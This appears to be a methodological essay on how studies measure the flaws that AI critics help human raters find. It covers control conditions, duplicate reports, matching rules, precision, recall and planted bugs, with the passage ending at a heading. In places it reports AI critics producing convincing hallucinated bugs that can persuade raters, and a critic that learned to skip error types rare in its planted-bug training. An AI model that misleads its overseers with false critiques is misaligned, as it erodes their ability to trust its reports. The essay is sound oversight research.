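| Unassisted, with a second pass | 1.20 | The gain comes only from looking again |
| With another person's list | 1.35 | Any second opinion would have helped as much |
| The critic's own list, no rater | 1.40 | The rater adds nothing to the critic |
| Assisted by the critic | 1.50 | |

The usual comparison gives a gain of 50%. But the critic adds only 25% to what raters would find on a second pass, and 11% to what they would find with a colleague's list. All three figures are correct, and which one matters depends on what a developer would do without the critic.

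**Equal time.** A study can rule out extra time as the cause of a gain by fixing the time in both conditions, or by showing that assisted raters were no slower. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did the latter for court cases in which the defendant never responded. Reviewers who used an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in deciding whether a case met the legal requirements, and took 24% to 34% less time, depending on the requirement.

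If researchers fix the time, the limit they choose affects the result. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught a third of the planted defects when it could look up only one line of a company's financial statement, and all of them when it could look up nine. An aid that pointed to the right line would seem very valuable with one look-up and useless with nine. Because the reviewer was an AI, the exact numbers don't carry over to people, but a study of human raters would benefit from testing more than one limit.

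A control with a **second unassisted pass** has to give raters the same total time as the assisted condition, or the value of a fresh look can't be separated from the value of more work. The 2022 experiment had no such control. The translators' net gains of 19% and 31% suggest that a second pass could have made a real difference, although summaries are a different task and the raters were not translators.

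One comparison gives raters suggestions written by a person, in the same form and number as the AI critic's. If the critic's list helps no more than the person's, the benefit may come from having any second opinion. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* describes a similar comparison in a British breast screening trial, between two human readers and one reader with an older kind of detection software. The two readers detected 7.06 cancers per 1,000 women, and the reader with software detected 7.02. The software could thus replace the second reader for detection, but it led to more women being called back for further tests, 3.9% against 3.4%.

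McAleese and colleagues made a less even comparison. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critic had found something that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. But the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. If those were a quarter of all the answers, for example, 24% of them would be 6% of the total, the same yield as from the second rater alone. The critic would still have saved work by showing people where to look.

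Sometimes the right comparison is a much simpler tool. Saunders and colleagues found that adding quotations from the passage to the critic's suggestions saved raters a little under a minute. Software that highlighted the longest stretches of wording the critique and the passage shared saved almost as much.

Without the critic's own list of flaws as a control, the rater's contribution is unknown. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), a machine marked 1.51 error spans per segment and raters who started from its marks ended with 1.63, while unassisted raters marked 0.45, so the assisted count was mostly a copy of the machine's. Riley and colleagues did not evaluate the automatic marks separately, so their results don't show whether the raters improved them.

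A raw count of flaws is a poor way to compare a human-AI team with the AI alone. The critic in the 2022 experiment wrote eight critiques per summary, far more than any group of raters reported, but many of its critiques were bad. McAleese and colleagues had people judge reviews without knowing who had written them. Reviewers working with a critic were no more comprehensive than the critic alone, but their reviews contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. The human reviewers therefore improved precision, which a flaw count would either not show or show as a loss.

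For recall, adding another AI system may be a better use of money than adding a person. In Litvak's test with 100 errors planted in psychology papers, all the AI systems together caught 93, compared with 71 for the best one. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. To show the value of a human partner on this kind of task, a study would have to compare the human-AI team with several AI systems as well as with one.

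## When are two reported flaws the same flaw?

Litvak had a list of every planted error, so Litvak could count repeated reports of an error once and work out how many errors the AI systems caught together. When flaws haven't been listed in advance, someone has to decide which reports describe the same one. For example, a rater who writes two differently worded critiques of the same wrong date has found one flaw.

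Repetition does not always distort a comparison between conditions:

ratio of reports = ratio of distinct flaws × (assisted reports per distinct flaw ÷ unassisted reports per distinct flaw).

If both groups repeat themselves equally often, the factor in brackets is 1 and the repeats cancel out. But a critic could raise it above 1. Someone who writes a list alone can see what is already on it, but the 2022 critic produced each suggestion separately, so several suggestions could make the same point.

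### Three chances to remove duplicates

Researchers can remove duplicates from the critic's suggestions before raters see them, from each rater's finished list, and from the combined lists of several raters. Saunders and colleagues describe doing this only for the critic's suggestions.

Their filter seems to have removed little more than exact repetitions. One printed sample comes from a separate test of how helpful the critiques were, for which the researchers removed duplicates in a similar way. In it, a summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights calls property rights and religious freedom "foremost principals". The model wrote eight critiques, and the five left after filtering all concern this misspelling. Three say that the word should be "principles", and two of those differ only in a final period. The other two wrongly propose adding an "l" or an "a". A human judge marked the first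 three helpful and rejected the other two, so even a count of only the helpful critiques would be three for a single flaw.

Other samples contain looser paraphrases. For a summary about the family of Noël Oakeshott, the judge marked six of eight critiques helpful. Four are requests for just the children's names, one is for the number of sons and the number of daughters, and one is for the names and the numbers. We would count these as two flaws at most.

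Helpfulness labels can't replace a check for duplicates. One sample, about a story set in a world with an eighth day, has three critiques with nearly the same wording, all about the answer's failure to mention the "Transitioners". The judge marked one helpful and two unhelpful. The judge may have been rejecting repeats, but the repeats in the "principals" sample were marked helpful.

These critiques come from a different test, so they aren't part of the 50% figure, but they show what a list could look like after filtering. The researchers had also tried a model that wrote a whole list of critiques at once, which they thought might produce fewer duplicates. They switched to single critiques to keep the setup simple.

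Duplicates can next be removed when a rater has finished a list. *Argumentation models for usability problem analysis in individual and collaborative settings* (2018), a paper from research on software usability, treats filtering a single list as a separate step before lists are merged. In the 2022 experiment, this filtering was left to the raters, who were told to write "different" critiques. OpenAI's claim of "50% more flaws" therefore depends on raters not repeating themselves more with the critic than without it.

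Some assisted raters accepted overlapping suggestions. In one sample, a model-written summary of Andrew Birkin's character begins with his parents, his sister and his schools. The unassisted rater wrote one critique, that the earlier part had nothing to do with the question. The assisted rater used two suggestions, that the sentence about the sister was irrelevant and that the summary included extraneous information. The assisted list is twice as long, although the single unassisted critique covers about the same problems.

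For the misleading answers, repeats of the planted flaw don't explain the gain in valid critiques. Even if every valid critique that was neither clearly about the planted flaw nor clearly novel repeated that flaw, we calculate that assisted raters would still have found 53% more distinct flaws (0.69 per answer, against 0.45 for unassisted raters), close to the 55% gain in valid critiques. Novel critiques could still have repeated one another, and there was no similar check for the model-written summaries.

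The third chance, merging lists from different raters, did not affect the 50% figure, because only one rater per condition worked on each answer. Saunders and colleagues mention no labels in the released data that show which critiques refer to the same flaw, so anyone comparing the lists flaw by flaw would have to create those labels.

Merging becomes important when several raters check each item. Assisted raters all see the same suggestions, so their lists may overlap more. Suppose three unassisted raters each find two flaws, one that all three notice and one that nobody else does. Together they find four distinct flaws. Three assisted raters who all accept the same three suggestions find only three. The average list is 50% longer with assistance, but the group finds 25% fewer distinct flaws.

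### How much belongs in one critique

When Saunders and colleagues collected human critiques to train the critic, they asked for "relatively atomic" ones, meaning a critique should not point out several unrelated issues. They also asked writers to be specific and avoid remarks like "This answer could be better".

This instruction keeps a wrong date and an unrelated missing name out of the same critique. But it doesn't define when two issues are related or set a minimum size for a critique, so a rater can still split one omission into a separate critique for each missing detail.

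For example, both the honest and the misleading answers about Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs leave out some duties of each institution. One unassisted rater reported this as two critiques, one for each institution. Two other raters, one assisted and one not, combined them into one. The split made an unassisted list longer, so splitting doesn't always favor the critic.

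Blank answers are an extreme case. If each omission counts as a flaw, a blank answer has as many flaws as the passage has relevant facts. For a question about asynchronous programming, the misleading answer was "No answer". The unassisted rater wrote one critique, that the response could not be blank. The assisted rater used two suggestions, each naming something the answer should have explained.

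Raters can report even a planted flaw as two. In the story about Mike, the misleading answer says that he hides in the woods to urinate. The answer's writer recorded one intended critique, that the narrator only considers this possibility and that Mike actually had an accident and died. Both raters split this into two reports, one that Mike was not hiding and one that the answer left out his death. Because both did so, the ratio between them is unaffected, but the planted flaw appears twice in each list.

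### What each matching rule gets wrong

A matching rule defines what two reports must have in common to count as one flaw. Five rules are fairly natural for text, and each can mistake two different flaws for one or count the same flaw twice. The examples are ours.

| What the reports must share | Flaws it wrongly merges | Reports it fails to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A wrong name and a wrong date in the same sentence | Two reports of one wrong name that appears in two paragraphs |
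| Cause | Several false statements that all come from misreading one table | Two reports of a false number, if one rater blames a typing error and the other a misreading |
| Correction | A false claim and an irrelevant one in a sentence that both raters would delete | Two reports of one contradiction that the raters would resolve differently |
| Effect on the reader | A wrong dose and a missing warning that both make a drug seem safe | Two reports of a wrong dose, if one rater calls it confusing and the other dangerous |
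| Overlapping error spans | A misspelling inside a phrase that is also false | Two reports of a grammatical error, if one rater marks the noun and the other the verb |

Matching by **location** works well for a wrong word but badly for a complaint about a longer stretch of text. In a sample about the history of a church, the judge marked seven critiques helpful, all of them objections to unnecessary detail. Two are about the last sentence, one is about "the last few sentences", one is about the last four, one is about the church bells, and two are about the answer in general. Matching by location could give five flaws, while matching by correction might give one, since deleting the part about the bells would satisfy nearly all of the critics.

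Comparing **error spans** locates flaws more exactly, but it requires a threshold for how much overlap counts as a match. If one rater marks "at the court" and another marks "court", the spans share one of three words. A rule that accepts any overlap counts these as one flaw, while a rule that requires half of the marked words to overlap counts them as two.

Omissions are harder to match because a missing fact has no location in the summary. In one version of their data collection, Saunders and colleagues asked people to highlight text in the answer for critiques about accuracy or coherence, but in the original passage for critiques about coverage. A rule that compares only spans in the summary could not be applied to coverage critiques, which contributed the largest part of the 2022 gain.

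Matching by **cause** requires a guess about how the error came about, and people guess differently. MeasuringU's *Frameworks for classifying UI problems* describes a study in which two evaluators classified 39 software problems from a usability test. Their agreement was measured by kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.036 for cause, compared with 0.537 to 0.746 for three other attributes. Sorting problems is not quite the same as matching them, but matching by cause would depend on the same judgments.

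Matching flaws by their **correction** is more practical, because many critiques already propose one. Capra (2006), in *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing*, counted two problems as the same only if fixing either one would also fix the other. The rule has to work in both directions because a broad correction often includes a narrow one. Removing everything irrelevant from the summary about Birkin would remove the sentence about his sister, but removing only that sentence would leave the material about his parents and schools. Capra's rule therefore counts the assisted rater's two critiques as separate flaws, while a one-way rule would count them as one.

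Matching flaws by their **effect on the reader** comes closest to what a developer cares about. It is also the hardest method for a judge to apply, because the judge has to predict how someone else will understand the text.

### What usability researchers found

Usability researchers faced this problem decades before AI critics existed. They often compared evaluation methods by how many software problems each one uncovered, so they had to decide which problem descriptions were duplicates. In *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports*, Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson (1997) studied how researchers matched the problems experts predicted with the problems users actually had. They found that existing procedures lacked rigor or generality, and proposed a structured report format to make matching easier.

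The same idea could help with critiques, using a form that asks for the location, the error and the correction separately. But a form can change what people report. Woolrych, Hornbæk and colleagues (2011), in *Ingredients and Meals Rather Than Recipes*, describe follow-up studies in which a longer report form raised the validity of evaluators' predictions from 31% to between 48% and 63%. A study of a critic would therefore have to use the same form in both conditions.

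Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, tested directly whether the choice of technique matters. They gave 52 novices the same problem descriptions from three studies in which users had thought aloud while working with software. The novices matched the descriptions with one of four techniques:

- comparing the solutions to the problems
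- deciding what the application's owner should prioritize
- applying a model by Lavery and colleagues
- classifying each problem with the User Action Framework, a tree of categories

The techniques led to different groups and different numbers of grouped and unique problems. The novices were computer science students, so experienced judges might have done better.

But another study gives little reason to expect that. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices run usability tests and then match the resulting problems, alone and in teams. Ten experts independently matched the same problems. Novices seemed to agree more when they worked in teams, but individuals, teams and experts still disagreed fundamentally about which problems were similar. Hornbæk and Frøkjær proposed that researchers stop assuming a correct matching exists.

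This claim goes too far for some flaws in a summary. If two raters both write that a date should be May 3 rather than May 5, they have found the same flaw. But the claim seems right for omissions and irrelevant details, where the text doesn't determine whether three missing facts are one flaw or three.

Broader categories usually make agreement easier. According to MeasuringU, ten experts who used the User Action Framework to classify 15 problems had a kappa of 0.978 at the first level of the tree, 0.719 at the fifth and 0.299 at the sixth. Agreement was higher at the first level partly because it offers fewer options. Judges who apply a loose matching rule may also agree more, but the rule hides differences that could matter to someone correcting the text.

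Whether judges work alone or together may also matter. Law and Hvannberg (2008), in *Problems of consolidating usability problems*, found that novices who worked together to merge problems ended up with fewer problems and higher severity ratings, and thought that novices were easily persuaded when they had to negotiate. Hvannberg and Law (2017), in *Novice evaluators' behavior when consolidating usability problems individually or collaboratively*, report a similar pattern among eight novices, who tended to keep problems when working alone but merge or discard them when working in pairs. But *Consolidation of usability problems with novice evaluators re-examined* (2020) found no significant difference between working alone and working with a partner when 45 novices each merged four lists. The evidence that pairs merge more is therefore weak. Researchers can avoid the question by having the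 same judges, working in the same way, handle the lists from both conditions.

Capra's study is an example of a careful procedure. Forty-four evaluators watched the same ten-minute recording of people using a movie website and wrote 409 problem descriptions. Three judges compared these with a master list and added any missing problems, which brought the list to 41. A description could match several problems, and several descriptions could match the same problem. Evaluators received credit for problems on the list, so splitting one problem into three descriptions or combining three problems in one description didn't change their credit.

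The judges worked alone at first and did not know whether a report came from a student or a professional. Capra accepted a match if at least two judges had made it, and reviewed those that only one had made. The whole process took about 170 hours, which we calculate is roughly 25 minutes per description. Counting flaws is much less appealing as a quick measure if every study has to match them this way.

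Researchers still have to choose how finely to divide problems in the master list. Woolrych and colleagues call matching and merging a major source of confounds in comparisons of usability methods, because a difference in matching can look like a difference between the methods. Hornbæk (2010), in *Dogmas in the assessment of usability evaluation methods*, went further and criticized the field for relying on inadequate measures and concentrating on which method wins. Comparing assisted and unassisted raters also means picking a winner by the number of problems found, and it has the same weakness.

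### The same reports under two rules

An invented example shows how much the rule can change the result. A news article reports that a city has closed the Mill Street bridge because inspectors found cracks on May 3. The repairs will cost $4 million and take six months, and the state will pay. The article also gives some of the bridge's history. The summary has three sentences:

1. The city has closed the Hill Street bridge.
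2. Inspectors found cracks in it on May 5.
3. The bridge opened in 1931 and got a new coat of paint in 1988.

The unassisted rater reports four flaws and the assisted rater eight. All the reports are reasonable.

| What the report says | Unassisted reports | Assisted reports | Sentence to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street name is wrong | 1 | 2 | First |
| The date is wrong | 1 | 1 | Second |
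| The cost of the repairs is missing | 1 | 1 | A new one about the repairs |
| The length of the repairs is missing | 1 | 1 | A new one about the repairs |
| The summary doesn't say who will pay | 0 | 1 | A new one about the repairs |
| The year of opening is irrelevant | 0 | 1 | Third |
| The year of repainting is irrelevant | 0 | 1 | Third |
| Total | 4 | 8 | |

Under the strict rule, which is Capra's, two reports describe the same flaw only if fixing either one would fix the other. This merges only the two reports about the street name. The loose rule merges reports if changing, adding or deleting one sentence could fix them all. It counts the missing details about the repairs as one flaw and the two irrelevant years as another.

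| Rule | Unassisted | Assisted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 4 | 8 | 100% more |
| Strict | 4 | 7 | 75% more |
| Loose | 3 | 4 | 33% more |

Under the strict rule, the assisted rater found three flaws that the unassisted rater missed, but under the loose rule only one, the unnecessary sentence about the bridge's history. An editor who has to correct every detail may prefer the strict rule, while someone who wants to know how many parts of the summary need work may prefer the loose one.

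A looser rule can make the critic look more useful or less useful. Here it shrinks the gain because the assisted rater wrote more of the reports that it merges. If the unassisted rater had done most of the splitting, as with the duties of the two institutions in Azerbaijan, merging would have increased the gain.

### What a study should report

A study that counts distinct flaws should state its matching rule precisely enough for someone else to apply it. The rule should cover omissions, blank answers and general complaints that include more specific ones, since these cause much of the difficulty in matching. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever one gives the larger gain.

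Readers also need to know who matched the reports and whether the matchers knew which ones came from assisted raters. One good procedure is to pool the reports on each item from both conditions, shuffle them, match them in a single pass, and only then separate them by condition. This helps keep the matching standard the same for both conditions.

Removing the labels may not hide which raters had assistance, because assisted raters in the 2022 experiment edited few of the suggestions they used. The sentence "The response includes extraneous information not useful for the task" appears word for word among the critiques in four of the published samples. A judge who had read a few dozen lists might recognize the critic's stock phrases. This may have been less of a problem in 2022 than it would be with many other critics, because the 2022 critic imitated the raters' style. One unassisted rater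 wrote almost the same sentence about extraneous information.

At least two judges should match the reports independently, and the study should give their agreement in a form that isn't misleading, because a plain percentage can be high even when the judges reach very different counts. The assisted rater's eight reports about the bridge form 28 possible pairs. The strict rule matches one of these pairs, and the loose rule matches that pair and four others. A judge following the strict rule would count seven flaws and a judge following the loose rule would count four, yet they would agree on 24 of the 28 pairs, or 86%. Most pairs are obviously different flaws, so judges easily agree on them. Kappa corrects for this and is only 0.29 (our calculation). It also helps to give the number of distinct flaws each judge found in each condition.

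Finally, the study should repeat the comparison under a second reasonable rule. If the assisted list is 75% longer under one rule and 33% longer under the other, the abstract should include both figures.

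## How can a study tell real flaws from false or trivial ones?

After researchers remove duplicates, some of the remaining flaws may still be hallucinated or trivial. Researchers need to check for both, and each kind of check measures something slightly different.

### Why a false critique can look like a true one

When a rater accepts a convincing but false critique of good work, the list grows by one flaw and the rating falls, just as they would after a true critique of bad work. Saunders and colleagues pointed this out in 2022. The same wording can also mislead someone who checks the list afterwards and knows no more than the rater. The checker needs evidence from outside the critique, such as the writer's record of what is wrong with the work or the result of running a program.

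A published sample from McAleese and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell real flaws from false or trivial ones. A person had written Python code to encrypt and decrypt text, and the critic made two specific complaints. One was that the code uses the pycryptodome library under the name "Crypto" instead of the preferred "Cryptodome". The other was that the code ignores the authentication tag, so the recipient can't tell whether someone has altered the message.

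McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the critic's comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. We think it is the first, because the standard pycryptodome package does use the name "Crypto", and a separate package uses "Cryptodome". The second comment describes a real weakness. The two sound equally expert, and a rater who doesn't know the library could easily accept both or reject both.

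### What each check can measure

| Check | What it can measure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the work judges the critique | Precision, and recall for flaws the author knows about | Authors overlook their own mistakes or defend them |
| A second rater judges the critique | Precision | A false critique can convince the second rater too |
| A second rater looks for flaws independently | Agreement, which is neither precision nor recall | The second rater misses real flaws |
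| An expert panel reviews the work | Precision, and recall if the panel searches everything | Experts disagree, and their time is expensive |
| An objective test | Whether the work fails, and precision if the test targets the reported flaw | Tests miss some flaws and reject some good work |
| A match to a planted flaw | Recall for planted flaws | Other reports remain unchecked |

Authors know what they meant to do, but people judge their own work generously. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors typically overrated critiques they had written themselves.

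Software companies can also see how developers respond to a critique. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's automated code reviewer, Trębacz (2025) reported that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), developers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. These figures are related to precision, but a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or put off fixing a real bug. They also don't measure recall, because they leave out the flaws the reviewer missed.

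### Second raters and expert panels

The best source of expert-checked flaws among the studies discussed here is *FindTheFlaws*, the 2025 collection by Recchia and colleagues. It has five sets of questions with long solutions, and the flaws come from different places:

| Set | Origin of the flaws | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science and finance) | GPT-4 put errors into experts' solutions | The researchers reviewed and revised each one |
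| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4's own mistakes on exam questions | Two clinicians and the official answer key |
| CELS (law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban) | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for both the right and the wrong answer | Two or three experts judged every sentence |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (advanced science) | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions and experts revised most of them | Experts marked the step with the first error |
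| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 put bugs into working programs | Test cases and two programmers |

On the surgery questions in CELS, when one doctor objected to a sentence, the other often did not. Two doctors checked 2,383 sentences, nearly always independently. Recchia and colleagues labeled a sentence flawed if both doctors objected to it, correct if neither did, and ambiguous if only one did. They labeled 598 sentences flawed and 479 ambiguous, so for 44% of the sentences that drew any objection, only one of the two doctors objected (our calculation).

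When only one of two doctors raises an objection, it may be mistaken, but it is often plausible that the other doctor missed a real flaw. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that experts and AI models listed for papers on cancers linked to microbes. The experts generally listed different, complementary limitations, whereas the AI models listed similar ones. So if a second expert doesn't mention a flaw, that is only weak evidence against it, and agreement between two AI models does little to confirm that a flaw is real.

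Recchia and colleagues left the ambiguous sentences out of their tests of AI models. This gives a cleaner answer key, but the scores apply only to flaws that experts agree on. A critic might do worse on the disputed sentences, where raters would probably need the most help.

Researchers can instead show the second rater the reported flaw and ask whether it is real. The rater then has to judge the flaw rather than stay silent about it, but this brings back the risk that a false critique will persuade them. To measure that risk, researchers can mix in critiques they know are false, as Riley and colleagues did with error spans in translations, and count how many the rater accepts.

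Experts also agree more about whether something is wrong than about what is wrong. On the law questions in CELS, an expert's labels matched the recorded ones for 90% of the sentences, but the expert identified the recorded error in only 59% of the sentences recorded as flawed. On the medical questions, a clinician identified the recorded error in 34% of the flawed answers. A study that accepts a flaw only if it matches one expert's description would therefore reject many flaws that another expert would accept.

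Experts' expectations may also influence their judgments. Recchia and colleagues chose medical questions that GPT-4 had mostly answered wrongly, but they told the clinicians about its poor record only before the last 170 of the 319 questions. One clinician agreed with the model 69% of the time before this warning and 58% afterwards, while the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. The questions before and after the warning were different, so the warning may not fully explain the drop. Still, a study should tell its checkers the same thing about flaws from both conditions.

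Deciding which real flaws are trivial is a separate problem. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI system had flagged in 60 papers about AI. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Of the confirmed mistakes, the system labeled 76 as more substantive, the human reviewers labeled 86, and both labeled 62. They therefore disagreed about 38 of the 100 mistakes that at least one of them had labeled more substantive (our calculation).

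### What an objective test can settle

Studies of code can check for flaws by running tests instead of relying on opinion. Recchia and colleagues used the original test cases to confirm that each altered program in Python650 really had a bug. They also asked every programmer who judged a program incorrect to supply an input on which it fails. Studies could require critiques to include such an input too, since anyone can run the program on it and see whether it fails as described.

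A failed test proves that a program is wrong, but not that a critique of it gives the right reason. Recchia and colleagues had programmers check GPT-4's explanations for 648 programs, one for each program. All the explanations reached the correct verdict on whether the program worked, but the programmers still found problems in 323 of them. A study that accepted every critique of a failing program as valid could count many false flaws.

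A passed test doesn't prove that the work is good. One program that McAleese and colleagues used was supposed to open only files in a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path started with those characters, and the critic correctly objected that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would pass too. Tests that try only the right folder and a folder with a completely different name would not reveal this flaw.

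Tests can also reject good work. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an AI agent had to give average purchase amounts but was not told how to round them. The agent answered 400.75, but the stored solution was 400.7475035663338, so the automatic check marked the answer wrong.

### The CriticGPT study

McAleese and colleagues made the most thorough attempt among these studies to replace the raw count with a better measure. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF to write code reviews. A review consisted of several comments, each attached to a quotation from the code. The researchers compared reviews by CriticGPT, ordinary ChatGPT, paid reviewers working alone, and reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments.

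The researchers used two sets of mostly short Python programs that ChatGPT had written. For the first set, contractors inserted subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. The second set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and an earlier rater had noticed. In both sets, the researchers therefore had a description of at least one known bug.

Contractors then saw four reviews of the same program side by side, along with the description of the known bug. They didn't know who or what had written each review, and they never evaluated their own. For each review they answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "unsure":

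- Did it point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem, meaning a hallucinated bug?

They also rated each review's conciseness and overall quality. The first two questions relate to recall and the next two to precision, so a long list of bad comments could no longer count as a success.

Both AI critics caught many more inserted bugs than the reviewers working alone. On the natural bugs, reviewers with CriticGPT wrote much more comprehensive reviews than reviewers without it, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Assistance improved recall but lowered precision. Reviewers working alone included the fewest nitpicks and hallucinated bugs, followed by reviewers with CriticGPT, CriticGPT by itself, and ChatGPT.

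This difference does not show up in the overall ratings. On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of unassisted reviewers in 62.8% of comparisons, and preferred assisted reviewers' work to that of unassisted reviewers in 60.4%. The 95% intervals, which we converted from the 69% intervals given by McAleese and colleagues, are about 58% to 67% and 56% to 65%. These ratings show no benefit from adding a human to the critic, although the separate questions show that human reviewers removed some of its bad comments.

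### More comments, more bugs and more false alarms

Part of the trade-off between catching more bugs and making more false or trivial claims comes from how McAleese and colleagues asked the questions. They asked whether a review contained "at least one" hallucinated bug, so a review with one counted the same as a review with five.

Suppose each comment has a 10% chance of being hallucinated, independently of the others. A review with two comments then has a 19% chance of containing at least one hallucinated bug, and one with five comments has a 41% chance (our calculation). The precision per comment is 90% in both cases. Asking whether a review contains any hallucinated bugs is reasonable, because the longer review takes more of its reader's time, but the answer doesn't measure precision in the usual sense.

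To find out whether a human partner improved the reviews or only made them shorter, the researchers compared human-AI teams with the critic alone at the same rate of nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. They varied how strongly their selection method favored longer reviews and plotted comprehensiveness against that rate, which gave a curve of the best results the critic could achieve alone. The teams were above the curve, so their reviews were more comprehensive than the critic's would have been at the same rate.

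McAleese and colleagues also found that contractors agreed with each other much more on whether a review had caught the known bug than on other questions, such as whether the review was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. The study therefore measures recall for a single bug more reliably than precision, which depends on questions that contractors answered less consistently.

A known bug also seems to help people compare whole reviews. When contractors chose the better of two reviews, they often disagreed if the reviews were of ordinary code with low ratings. They agreed considerably more if the code had an inserted bug and they were given a description of it. But the programs and bugs also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the description. An experiment could isolate it by showing people the same reviews with and without the description.

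### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

In the CriticGPT study, the inserted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones and harder for people to find. Contractors preferred AI reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones about 63% of the time on the natural bugs. So the critic's advantage depended a good deal on where the bugs came from.

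Some planted flaws also leave clues that natural ones may not. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts with planted errors. In one type of error, a paper's abstract claims a 2.5-fold speed-up, while the results still give the original figure of 2.25. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the two passages. If the scientists had measured the speed-up wrongly and used the wrong figure throughout, comparing the passages would not reveal the error.

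McAleese and colleagues checked for a similar problem by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models had difficulty, so the planted bugs had no very obvious giveaway. But before the researchers added the search for longer reviews, the critic had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Training a critic to find planted flaws may therefore improve its score while making it less useful on real work.

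How researchers select the flaws can also distort a comparison. McAleese and colleagues gave the contractors who inserted bugs access to a critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this strictly, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably subtler.

Such a rule can reverse a comparison between a critic and a human reviewer. Suppose the critic always catches half of all bugs and has a 50% chance of catching each of the others, so its recall is 75%. The human catches 60% of both kinds. If researchers keep only bugs that the critic misses at least once in three tries, they drop every bug that it always catches. On the remaining bugs, the critic's recall is 50% and the human's is still 60%.

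In the actual study, CriticGPT beat the human reviewers despite this handicap, which makes the result more convincing. The handicap was probably smaller than in the example, since the contractors had tested their bugs against ChatGPT or an early version of CriticGPT. The set of natural bugs has the opposite bias. It included only bugs that a person had already found, so it lacked those that people almost never notice.

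Finally, counting how many planted flaws a critic finds doesn't measure how many of its reports are false. A critic that objected to every line of a program could get perfect recall. *To Err Is Human* addresses this by measuring precision separately. Researchers checked the mistakes the system flagged and found 83% precision on natural mistakes, then measured 60% recall on 90 mistakes they had inserted. Because the inserted mistakes were artificial, the system's recall on natural ones could be higher or lower.

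### Rechecking answers that a rater called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also looked for undiscovered natural flaws in the recheck of "flawless" answers described earlier. Second reviewers who saw the critique downgraded 24% of the answers the critic had flagged, compared with 6% of answers in a separate check without critiques.

The critic's choice of answers could explain much of the gap. The comparison also does not show how many of the problems were real. There was no known bug to compare them with, and most of the tasks did not involve code, so tests could not have settled the question either. The person who confirmed the problem had just read the critic's argument for it, and if a false critique persuaded that person, the study counted it as a success.

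Second raters working alone also miss flaws, so the 6% is not the true share of flawed answers. In the remaining 76% of flagged cases, the critique may have been false or trivial, or the reviewer may not have seen that it was right.

A stronger study would take a random sample of answers labeled "flawless", whether or not the critic had flagged them. It would randomly assign each answer to a reviewer who sees no critique, the critic's real output or a deliberately false critique. If false critiques lowered the ratings almost as often as real ones, much of the apparent benefit would come from persuasion. Experts could then check a sample from each group without knowing which group each answer came from.

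### Why checking only flagged items can't measure recall

*Counsel* is a collection of human verdicts on critiques of AI agents' work on customer service and data analysis tasks. AI critics examined each step of an agent's work and explained any error they found. Three data science professionals decided whether each critique was right, had found the right place but explained the error poorly, or should not have flagged the step at all. The three agreed well on a first batch of 15 tasks that they all judged, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of about 0.78.

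The verdicts were as follows. We calculated the percentages.

| Critic | Right | Right place, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged | Precision if only "right" counts | Precision if the right place is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 250 | 112 | 68 | 58% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 157 | 109 | 187 | 35% | 59% |
| Qwen3 | 148 | 68 | 32 | 60% | 87% |

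Precision depends on what counts as a valid flaw report. With all three critics combined, it is 49% if the report must explain the problem correctly and 75% if it only has to locate it. Location alone may be enough for a programmer who will investigate the problem anyway, but someone who can't judge the work without help also needs a correct explanation.

The annotators reviewed only tasks in which at least one critic had flagged an error, and judged only the flagged steps. Even this took them about 20 to 30 minutes per task. To find errors that the critics had missed, they would have had to do the whole evaluation themselves. The figures in the table therefore don't reflect errors that every critic missed, and Pisupati and colleagues say that their data can't measure recall.

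Because the critics examined the same work, we can still compare their recall without knowing what share of all flaws either one found. GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort made 250 correct critiques and Qwen3 made 148, so GPT-OSS-120B's recall was about 69% higher (our calculation). A study can compare the recall of assisted and unassisted raters in the same way.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

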